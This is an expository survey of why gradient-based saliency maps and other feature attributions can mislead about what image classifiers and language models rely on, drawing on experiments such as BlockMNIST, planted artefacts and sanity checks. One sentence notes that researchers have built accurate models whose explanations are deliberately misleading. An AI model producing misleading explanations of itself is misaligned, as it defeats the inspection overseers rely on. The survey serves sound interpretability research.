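*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this. Near an input, a function may rise, fall, stay flat or behave in some other way as one feature changes. Under mild conditions, for any such behaviour and any score for that feature, there is a function with that behaviour to which every complete and linear attribution method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, gives that score. In the worst case, then, inferring the local behaviour from the score is no better than guessing.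 The plain gradient does better at this because it reliably distinguishes sensitive from insensitive features if the changes are small enough.

A worst case over all possible functions might not describe trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They then varied single pixels by up to 10 percent of their range. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a pixel gave a higher average output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel.

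On images, every method, including the plain gradient, came close to random guessing. The results were similar for ranges between 1 and 50 percent. On tables of data, such as measurements of wine, gradients sometimes did much better, perhaps because the networks had learned simpler functions. The image tests show that on real networks the gradient, which is guaranteed to be accurate for tiny changes, can fail to predict the effect of even a modest change in one pixel. They don't measure how well a map predicts the effect of replacing an object, because they changed only one pixel at a time, and a single pixel usually has very little effect on an image classifier.

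Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded how much the output changed. The resulting map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Small squares each left too much of the subject visible to reveal its importance. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, so we should not expect it to recover the effect of covering the whole subject.

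### What readers infer from a bright region

The third premise is about people, and the evidence for it comes from studies of how they use saliency maps. *See What I Mean?* (2025) uses a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, to describe the likely process. The reader's attention goes to the most prominent red region of the heatmap, and the reader then interprets that region using what they know about the model, the data and the method. The example illustrates a cognitive model and is not an experimental result, but it shows where the reader infers content from pixels.

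*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether people make that inference correctly. The researchers collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. They trained four networks, each on a different version of this dataset. In one version the caption always matched the picture, and in the others random words replaced some or all of the captions. To estimate which cue each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

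Fifty online workers then looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker saw maps for one of two networks, one trained with captions that were always right and the other with captions that were always random. In each task, they saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They identified the more important cue 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They were highly confident in about as many wrong answers as right ones, so they could not tell when a map had misled them.

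The maps of cabs showed the clearest failures. For the network trained with correct captions, workers rated the caption as more important than the picture. This evidence is limited, because high accuracy without captions shows only that the picture is sufficient, and the caption might still affect the output when it is present. The case with random captions is more convincing. Those captions contained no information about the class, so training did not encourage the network to use them, yet workers saw no difference in importance between the caption and the picture.

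*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that the results were poor because saliency scores measure the importance of raw features, not the importance of concepts that people define, such as "the caption". This agrees with the two-pixel example. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, though, since the workers may also have struggled because the maps were noisy or had bright pixels on both the picture and the word.

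Saliency maps did better in a later test. In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), judges correctly identified the more important concept 71.67 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 65.83 percent with Integrated Gradients. However, the instructions printed in the paper read like prompts for an AI model, so these figures are weak evidence about human readers.

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that people tended to misread them. They assumed that the features highlighted in correctly classified images were relevant and that those highlighted in misclassified images were not. They also tended to infer that a prediction was correct when the map highlighted an informative area. This second inference is risky when the network is excessively invariant. A bright patch on a gazelle's head looks like evidence that the network recognised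 a gazelle, but the network might give the same output for a picture with no gazelle in it.

### The reply that maps show only sensitivity

Defenders of gradient maps can answer that the maps were never meant to measure the importance of content. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes between explaining a variation in the output, which a gradient does, and explaining the output itself. A gradient map of a rooster therefore shows which pixels to change to raise or lower the network's rooster score. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) draws the same distinction. On this reading, the map of the two-pixel classifier is correct, and the only mistake is the reader's, in interpreting it as a statement about brightness.

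The reply is correct for the plain gradient, but accepting it means giving up much of what people want from an explanation. Someone who asks why a network answered "gazelle" usually wants to know what in the picture led to that answer, and local sensitivity doesn't show that. The reply also doesn't cover methods that are presented as showing more than local sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that attributions could show a doctor which part of a medical image resulted in the network's recommendation. This claim is about the prediction itself, and a doctor would naturally take it to be about a lesion rather than separate pixels. Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing an attribution with the effect of an intervention is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

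Gradient maps are still useful for generating hypotheses. In the studies that Müller reviewed, the evidence of benefit was most consistent when people used saliency maps to find bugs and biases. Suppose a map of an X-ray is bright over a hospital's watermark. The watermark should not affect a diagnosis, so any sensitivity there is a reason to investigate. The map can't show whether removing the whole watermark would change the output, because the effects of its pixels might cancel. To find out, the developer can remove the watermark, run the network again and compare the outputs.

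Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly in this way. They calculate that for a watermark of ten pixels and a function whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which a 5 percent change to the pixels alters the output by over 1 percent, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so no one can test every possible change to an object that covers thousands of them. An ordinary network's output can also change much faster than the calculation assumes.

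Testing one specific replacement takes a single extra run of the network, but someone has to choose the replacement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as the main trade-off between the two approaches. Gradients need no reference value but cover only infinitesimal changes, while switching a feature off addresses a more natural question but requires deciding what "off" means. For the two-pixel classifier, replacing the picture with black changes the output from 1.8 to 0, which suggests that the content matters. Replacing it with the brighter picture leaves the output unchanged, and only this second test shows that the classifier can't tell night from day.

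## Models with the same predictions and different gradients

Excessive invariance concerns a single network that gives the same output for different images. Another weakness of saliency maps is that two networks can assign identical probabilities to every possible image and still have completely different logit gradients, so their maps of the same photograph can highlight different pixels.

### Adding the same term to every logit

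Softmax cancels any number added equally to all logits, even if that number depends on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what this means for gradients. Take any differentiable function $g$ of the image and build a second network with the logits

$$\tilde S_c(x)=S_c(x)+g(x)\quad\text{for every class }c$$

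Both networks have the same probabilities and the same loss for every image, but $\nabla\tilde S_c=\nabla S_c+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be anything, the gradient of any single logit can be too.

Suppose a network with two classes gives an image the logits $(2, 0)$, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The derivatives of the two logits with respect to pixel $x_1$ are 3 and −1, and neither logit depends on pixel $x_2$. Adding $100x_2$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for any value of $x_2$. If $x_2$ is 0.5, for example, the logits become $(52, 50)$ and the probabilities are still 0.88 and 0.12. But the derivative of the first logit with respect to $x_2$ rises from 0 to 100. In a map of the first logit's gradient, scaled by its largest value, $x_2$ appears at full brightness and $x_1$ at 3 percent of it.

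The other pixel-level methods don't help if they explain the same logit. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give $x_2$ a score of 50, and SmoothGrad gives it 100. None of them violates the axiom on unused inputs, because the logit does depend on $x_2$, even though the pixel has no effect on the probabilities.

The altered network computes a different function from images to logits, so implementation invariance doesn't require the two logit maps to match. Changing a network's weights without changing its logits is harmless by comparison. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied one set of weights in a transformer by a constant and divided a matching set by the same constant. This changed the gradients with respect to the weights but not the outputs or the gradients with respect to the input.

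### A distorted Grad-CAM map

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the effect on VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer and added the same multiple of that sum to all 1,000 logits. This left the network's output probabilities unchanged for every image.

They then made Grad-CAM maps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog. The maps computed from the altered network's logits concentrated on the upper left corner, regardless of the class. Those computed from its probabilities were the same as for the original network. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

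The position of the bright area is a little puzzling. Grad-CAM averages derivatives over all cells, so by the standard formula the added term should raise the weight of every feature map equally and brighten any cell with high total activation, wherever it is. A bright corner would fit a version that multiplies derivatives and activations cell by cell. With either version, the added term changes the logit map without changing the prediction.

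Other researchers have deliberately built models that give misleading explanations while remaining accurate.

### Why ordinary gradients still look meaningful

If logit gradients can be anything, it is odd that they often outline the object in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation treats the logits as a model of the images themselves. They define a joint probability density for images and classes,

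$$p(x,\,y=c)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal one. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the density of images within class $c$ is proportional to $e^{S_c(x)}$, and since $Z$ doesn't depend on the image,

$$\nabla S_c(x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=c)$$

On this reading, the logit gradient shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of its class. Srinivas and Fleuret call this density implicit because ordinary training does not require the network to model images.

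The role of the added term becomes clear if we split the logit in two:

$$S_c(x)=\log P_c(x)+\log\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$$

The first part is about the class. The second part is the log density of the image regardless of its class, up to a constant. Adding $g$ changes only the second part. In the example, the term $100x_2$ makes images with a bright $x_2$ far more probable under the implicit density, without affecting how the network classifies them.

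Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when the implicit density resembles the true distribution of images. To test it, they trained an 18-layer ResNet in four ways on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which fits the gradient of a log density to data by adding a penalty for each training image:

$$\mathrm{trace}\big(\nabla^2 S_c(x)\big)+\tfrac12\|\nabla S_c(x)\|^2$$

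The first term makes the logit curve downwards around the image and the second makes it flat there, so the image is near a peak of the density. Another version, anti-score-matching, pushed the curvature the opposite way, and another penalised only the length of the gradient.

To judge the densities, they started from random inputs, changed them to raise a chosen logit, and had a separately trained classifier identify the results:

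| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the saliency maps by replacing the pixels ranked least relevant with the image's mean value. Accuracy held up best for the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty, and worst for the one with anti-score-matching. This could mean that the first two networks tolerate damaged images better, so in a second test they used all four networks' maps to choose which pixels to replace, but measured accuracy only on the ordinary network. Its accuracy held up better with the maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks than with its own. This is strange if a map is supposed to explain one particular network, and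 it suggests that the maps partly reflect where the object is in the image.

The results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate the cause. Score matching includes a gradient penalty, and the penalty alone did better in the table, so smoother functions alone might explain the improvement. The ranking also depends on tuning. In a wider search, one score-matching setting reached 85.64 percent on generated images with an accuracy of 75.37 percent. More awkwardly, the ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, which makes it a poor model of photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would align the two densities. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proposes instead that gradients are more meaningful the more they point in directions in which real images vary.

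Ordinary training also tends to prevent large common terms. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows why, using the weights that connect one activation in the representation to all the logits. Raising these weights equally shifts every logit by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has no gradient that would raise or lower their sum. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, reduces the sum exponentially towards zero. Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on a VGG-16 network.

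Once these sums are close to zero, the average of the logits is nearly the same for every image, and we can recover the logits from the probabilities:

$$S_c(x)\approx\log P_c(x)-\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log P_k(x)+\text{constant}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The logit gradient of such a network does describe its probabilities, which weakens the claim that it is about something other than classification. But it gives equal weight to all the other classes, including hundreds that have practically no chance of being the answer.

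### Explaining probabilities or differences

The simplest remedy is to explain a probability instead of a logit. Its gradient is

$$\nabla P_c=P_c\sum_{k\ne c}P_k\,(\nabla S_c-\nabla S_k)$$

and any term common to all logits cancels in each difference. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities. They add that the gradient of the correct class's probability captures an input's whole effect on the loss, whereas the gradient of one logit doesn't.

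*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM maps before negative values are removed. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog. The probability map subtracts the map for "boxer", so it no longer highlights the dog.

The main cost is that these gradients shrink when the network is confident. The table continues the example with the added term $100x_2$:

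| Output explained | Derivative for $x_1$ | Derivative for $x_2$ | Derivative for $x_1$ at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First logit | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| First probability | 0.42 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Logarithm of the first probability | 0.48 | 0 | 0.004 |
| First logit minus second | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Rounding on a computer can erase the map of a confident prediction, even though rescaling would restore it in exact arithmetic. In an example from Cai, a ResNet-18 classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

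Taking the logarithm of the probability divides the whole gradient by $P_c$, so it doesn't change a rescaled gradient map. In Lerma and Lucas's tests, using the logarithm made hardly any difference to Grad-CAM, but it did affect a method that adds up gradients along a path, where $P_c$ varies from point to point.

Differences of logits avoid the shrinking, but someone has to choose the class to compare with. A method by Wang and Wang from 2022 compares with all of them at once:

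$$\nabla S_c-\sum_{k\ne c}\alpha_k\nabla S_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{P_k}{1-P_c}$$

This is exactly the gradient of the log odds, $\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$. It is proportional to the probability gradient but lacks the tiny factor.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on nine networks. They changed each pixel value in ImageNet photographs by up to 0.003, following each kind of gradient in turn. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, while following either the weighted difference or the difference from the strongest rival class raised the probability and the accuracy. Subtracting the average gradient of all other classes also cancels any term common to all the logits, but it gave much the same result as the plain logit gradient. Removing the arbitrary part of a logit gradient is therefore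 not enough to make it a good guide to the prediction.

Eriksson and colleagues also used Grad-CAM on a classifier of bird species, choosing photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10 percent. This second species had, on average, 28.8 percent of the top two species' combined probability. When they blurred everything except the regions marked as evidence for the second species, its share rose to 46.1 percent with logit maps and 75.9 percent with weighted differences.

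These maps, however, show only what distinguishes the classes. If a patch of fur supports "husky" and "shih-tzu" equally, it disappears from the map of the difference between them, even if the network needs it to recognise a dog. Cai proposes explaining $S_c+\log P_c$, which keeps the shared evidence and avoids the failure on the axolotl. But the sum contains one plain logit, so a term common to all the logits would distort the map again.

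Tests give no simple rule for whether to compute attributions from probabilities or logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods like Grad-CAM did better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while results for plain gradients varied. Lerma and Lucas suggest nearly the opposite, because vanishing gradients affect Grad-CAM more than Integrated Gradients.

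### Agreement on labels or on the data alone

Using probabilities removes the ambiguity only between networks whose probabilities are equal for all images. If two networks only predict the same classes, their gradients can be unrelated. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for classifiers that choose between two classes by the sign of one output. The proof starts with any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function, and shifts it above zero where the original classifier's output is positive and below zero where it is negative. The resulting classifier makes the same predictions as the original, but away from the decision boundary it has the gradient of the arbitrarily chosen function.

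Models with nearly equal outputs can also have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a rapid oscillation, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=100{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 100.

In practice, people compare networks only on images from some dataset, which leaves even more room for the gradients to differ. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black. If $x_j$ is one of them and black is zero, adding $100x_j$ to just one logit changes the derivatives of both the logit and the probabilities, but it changes no output on any digit, so testing on more digits of the same kind would never reveal the difference.

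Training doesn't determine such derivatives either. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that if all training inputs lie in a linear subspace and training uses no regularisation such as weight decay, the components of the first layer's weights perpendicular to that subspace never change. Each update to these weights is a linear combination of training inputs, which have no component in those directions. A saliency map can therefore partly reflect the network's random initial weights.

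Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version. It concerns activations inside language models instead of pixels. Let $F(H)$ be the model's output for activations $H$, and let an intervention add an edit $\Delta(H)$ to them. The attribution of the intervention is its average first-order effect:

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

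Let $V$ contain all directions that we can build from differences between observed activations. Choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and an observed point $h_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(h)=F(h)+\zeta\cdot(h-h_1)$$

For every observed $h$, the difference $h-h_1$ lies in $V$, so the extra term is zero and the two functions agree. But the term changes the gradient by $\zeta$ and the attribution by $\bar u\cdot\zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. If $\bar u$ has a nonzero component $\bar u_\perp$ orthogonal to $V$, setting $\zeta=s\,\bar u_\perp$ changes the attribution by $s\|\bar u_\perp\|^2$. Since $s$ can be any number, the observations are compatible with every value of the attribution.

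The result rests on these assumptions:

- The evidence consists only of observed activations and a target, which is a linear function of the model's output, possibly with a constant and noise that averages to zero. It includes no gradients and no interventions.
- The output after an intervention is $F(H+\Delta(H))$, with the same $F$ as before.
- $F$ has a continuous gradient, and neither grows faster than a polynomial. The average squared lengths of the gradient and the edit are finite.
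- The functions under consideration include $F$, and adding a linear function and a constant to any of them gives another function under consideration.
- The average edit is not a combination of differences between observed activations.

The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption, because someone who knew in advance that $F$ ignores the unobserved directions could rule out every alternative. Guo and colleagues stress that anyone with access to the model can compute its gradients and determine the value for that model. The theorem limits what we can learn by observing a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that a gradient map computed from the weights is wrong.

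The last assumption held almost completely in their data. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the observed differences spanned at most ten directions, and the typical edit lay almost entirely outside those directions.

The linear argument may not apply to photographs, because ImageNet has over a million images, enough for their differences to span all 150,528 directions. Guo and colleagues credit Anders and colleagues (2020) with an earlier argument about classifiers' input gradients, which uses directions leading away from the data. For curved data, such as points on the circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$, adding $s(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)$ to the output changes nothing on the data, but it adds $2s(x_1,x_2)$ to the gradient. This vector points straight out of the circle and can have any length. Adding a linear function couldn't achieve this, because the differences between points on the circle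 span the whole plane, so the candidates must include curved functions too.

### The relation to excessive invariance

Excessive invariance is a failure of a single network, but many networks can make the same predictions without any of them failing. For example, adding $100x_2$ to all the logits of a perfect classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, although its logit maps become useless. Conversely, a network can be excessively invariant even though its own gradient is completely determined.

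The softmax example can show both problems. Suppose a change in $x_2$ alters the correct label. The probabilities don't depend on $x_2$, so the classifier is excessively invariant to that change, but the logit map shows $x_2$ at full brightness. This error is more direct than the one in the two-pixel classifier that responded only to contrast, where each bright pixel did affect the output on its own. It is also easier to fix, because a map of the probabilities gives $x_2$ zero. Switching to probabilities can't fix maps that highlight the difference between Jacobsen and colleagues' metamers, because the metamers share all their logits and therefore all their probabilities.

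In the digits with coloured tags, the tag $x_1$ and the shape $x_2$ always agree during training, so the functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ give the same outputs on the training data. But their gradients are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The data determine how the output changes when tag and shape change together, but not when only one changes. A network that learned $x_1$ would be excessively invariant to the shape. Its gradient map would correctly leave the shape dark, but nobody could have predicted this from the network's outputs on the training images.

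## Experiments with features known to be irrelevant

The objection to gradient maps did not establish how often the maps of trained networks highlight content that the networks ignore. Measuring this requires knowing what a network cannot be using, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. Researchers have therefore built images with an uninformative part, planted artefacts that a network had to rely on, and changed networks in ways whose effect they could calculate. Misleading maps were common in these experiments, but excessive invariance was not the main cause in any of them.

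### Training on the brightest or the darkest pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that input values with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, begins with a trained network and ranks the values in every image by the size of their gradients. It then makes two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$ percent of values in each image and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom $k$ percent. A new network of the same design trains on each copy, and the score is the difference in accuracy on test images masked in the same way:

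$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{top }k)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom }k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the values with small gradients were more useful to the new network than those with large gradients.

The results for standard networks were poor. A small fully connected network scored positively on photographs of house numbers, but a similar network did no better than a random ranking on Fashion MNIST. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ten broad ImageNet classes, the score was negative whenever the masked images kept less than about 40 percent of their values. Robust networks scored clearly above zero, and their scores rose with the size of the changes used in adversarial training. Standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 were also compared at $k=20$ and scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarial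 training raised the score to about 15.

These numbers are hard to interpret because DiffROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the pixels, not what the original network does with them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can go wrong. When two inputs are redundant, like the digits and their coloured tags, a network retrained on the one the original ignored will be just as accurate, so a correct attribution to the other will earn no credit. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, and that it can't rank features that are all equally informative. A negative score may therefore reflect a bad map or a bad test, and on natural images there is no way to tell which.

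### An uninformative block that lights up

BlockMNIST removes this uncertainty. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other, in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same drawing in every image, a square crossed by lines, so it carries no information about the class.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blackened the null block, the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image. Yet the standard networks' gradient maps were bright on both blocks, while the robust networks' maps were bright only on the digit. The same contrast appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits as classes.

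Shah and colleagues attribute the bright null block to feature leakage, their term for when the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features. To test this, they trained networks on BlockMNIST-Top, a version in which the digit is always in the upper block. The lower block was then dark in the maps of standard networks too. They also ruled out leftover effects of the random initial weights, because gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

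A simplified version of the task shows why leakage happens. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, the label is its sign, and the other nine are zero. The function

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

classifies every input correctly. For the input $(1,0,\dots,0)$ only $x_1$ contains a signal, but the derivatives with respect to all of the first five inputs are 1. These derivatives are correct. If a signal began to appear in $x_2$, the output would change just as fast as if the signal in $x_1$ grew. The gradient describes what the network would do with a signal in each place, whereas a reader usually wants to know where the signal is.

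A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient cannot show where the signal is in a particular input. Shah and colleagues prove that the gradient of a more flexible network can also fail to show this. In their general version, each input consists of $d$ blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and weak enough noise, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose loss gradient has the same non-zero length in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the others. They prove only that such a classifier exists, but in their experiments on the ten-number task, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units also gave equal weight to all five possible positions.

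Shah and colleagues tested five other attribution methods on BlockMNIST, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and all five also highlighted the null block of standard networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in the ten-number task, where the empty positions contain zeros, but the null block contains a drawing whose lines can still receive a score. One of the five methods, occlusion, uses no gradients. It covers small patches of the image and records how the output changes, so its highlighting of the null block suggests that the drawing influences the output a little, although not enough to change the predicted class. A map may therefore correctly show what affects a logit and still mislead a reader who wants to know what determines the predicted class.

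Excessive invariance doesn't explain any of these results. The networks were right to give the same class with and without the drawing, since a person would too. The comparison with BlockMNIST-Top is even evidence against that explanation. Networks trained on that version were only about 55 percent accurate when the digit moved to the lower block, so they had failed to learn to depend on digits there, which a person would consider relevant. Yet their maps were cleaner than the misleading maps of the networks that could read a digit in either block.

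### How adversarial training removes the leakage

On the ten-number task, Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 per input made the gradient highlight the one position with a signal. This may be because the sum above is not robust to such changes. An attacker can lower each of the first five inputs by 0.35, which takes the output for $(1,0,\dots,0)$ from 1 to $1-5\times0.35=-0.75$ and reverses the class.

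A robust function has to disregard small values. One that does is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-0.35)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j-0.35)\big]$$

The same attack now lowers the output only from 0.65 to 0.30, so the predicted class does not change. The derivative is 1 at the position with the signal and 0 at the empty positions, where a slight change no longer affects the output.

The map is clean because the function has gained an invariance to any signal weaker than 0.35, whether or not a person would see it. Jacobsen and colleagues' black-and-white digit classifier similarly loses strokes drawn in medium grey. A clean map from a robust network is therefore good evidence about where the network is sensitive, but it doesn't show that the network responds to everything it should.

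### Planted artefacts in photographs of birds

Whereas BlockMNIST images include a part that the network doesn't need, Zhou and colleagues made one part of each photograph necessary. They collected photographs of bird species that a classifier often confuses, 1,200 per species, and used two species at a time. They replaced the original labels with random positive or negative labels, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then altered every photograph with a positive label in one of five ways: blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or printing a watermark.

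Without the artefact, no classifier can expect to do better than 50 percent. The chance of getting at least 95 percent right on 200 test images by guessing is below one in $10^{43}$, so a network that accurate must use the artefact. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the total attribution that fell inside the region $F$ that the artefact could occupy:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

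where $s_i$ is the score of input $i$. They argued that this share should be close to 100 percent. The region has to include every place where an artefact might appear, even in photographs without one, because a network can base a negative answer on the absence of a watermark.

Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained, 70 percent passed 95 percent accuracy. None of the five attribution methods reliably put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, put an average of 69 percent there when the region covered 40 percent of the image, compared with the 40 percent expected from random scores. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map could easily mislead someone about the reason for a negative prediction.

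In further tests, the share should have risen during training as the network learned to use the artefact and became more accurate. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations. No method reliably found the less visible artefacts, which developers would most need help finding.

Zhou and colleagues chose this design partly because of a flaw in earlier planted-feature tests. One paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and treated any attribution to the animal as an error. But when they trained a network on that dataset, it could classify accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so attribution to the animal might have been correct. Assigning labels by coin flip avoids this problem because the animal no longer predicts the label.

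Their standard is still too strict for some of the artefacts. Knowing how bright the rest of a photograph is helps a network decide whether someone has dimmed the centre. The surroundings are unrelated to the label, but comparing the centre with them removes the natural variation in brightness between scenes, so they act as a suppressor variable, like the channel that records only the heartbeat. A network that makes this comparison depends on pixels outside the region, and a correct map of its function should highlight them. Some of the missing attribution may therefore be an error in the test rather than in the maps. This argument is weaker for a watermark, because a network can recognise it from the region itself.

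Invariance plays little part in these failures. The networks responded strongly to the planted artefact, but the maps often failed to show it. The opposite error is to highlight something that doesn't affect a network's output. The two errors are connected because the scores in this test have a fixed total, so any of the total that didn't go to the artefact went to parts of a bird that couldn't have improved the network's accuracy on their own.

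### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the inputs and the network together so that the outputs stayed exactly the same. They added a fixed vector $m$ to every image and subtracted its effect from the constants in the first layer. For a unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$,

$$w^T(x+m)+(b-w^Tm)=w^Tx+b$$

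Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second version for values from −1 to 0 by changing the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. Everything after the first layer is identical in the two networks, and so is the input gradient. They argued that the two networks' saliency maps should match, since both networks do the same thing with every digit.

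The plain gradient maps matched. The maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline changed, but those from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline stayed the same. SmoothGrad's maps changed only when those of the method it was averaging did.

An example with two pixels shows where the difference comes from. Let $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$, and let the first pixel be white and the second black. On the original scale the input is $(1,0)$, and gradient times input gives $(2,0)$. After subtracting 1 from every value, the input is $(0,-1)$ and the adjusted function is $2x_1+x_2+3$. The output is still 2, but gradient times input now gives $(0,-1)$, so all the attribution has moved from the white pixel to the black one.

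Zero means black on the first scale and white on the second, so the first map compares the picture with a black one and the second compares it with a white one. Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(-1,-1)$, which is black on the second scale, returns $(2,0)$ again.

Kindermans and colleagues then used a pattern instead of a constant. They drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input reproduce the drawing:

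$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\nabla f(x)}-x$$

where $\hat s$ is the drawing and the division is separate for each pixel. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. The maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients, with either baseline, then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Their "black" baseline didn't help this time because it was a uniform picture with the lowest value in the dataset, and so didn't contain the cat.

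Moving the baseline by the same pattern would remove the cat, since $(x+m)-(x'+m)=x-x'$. The failure therefore comes from the baseline, which the user of the method chooses, and not from a weakness in the classifier. It is still a practical problem because preprocessing often rescales images, and someone who doesn't know how they were rescaled can't tell what a baseline of zero stands for. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in a map of a digit, but might not notice the equivalent in a model for sound or text.

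### Randomising the network or its labels

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the saliency maps at each stage. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

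Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation did not. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Its maps of a bird hardly changed even after every layer of an Inception v3 network had been given random weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained network.

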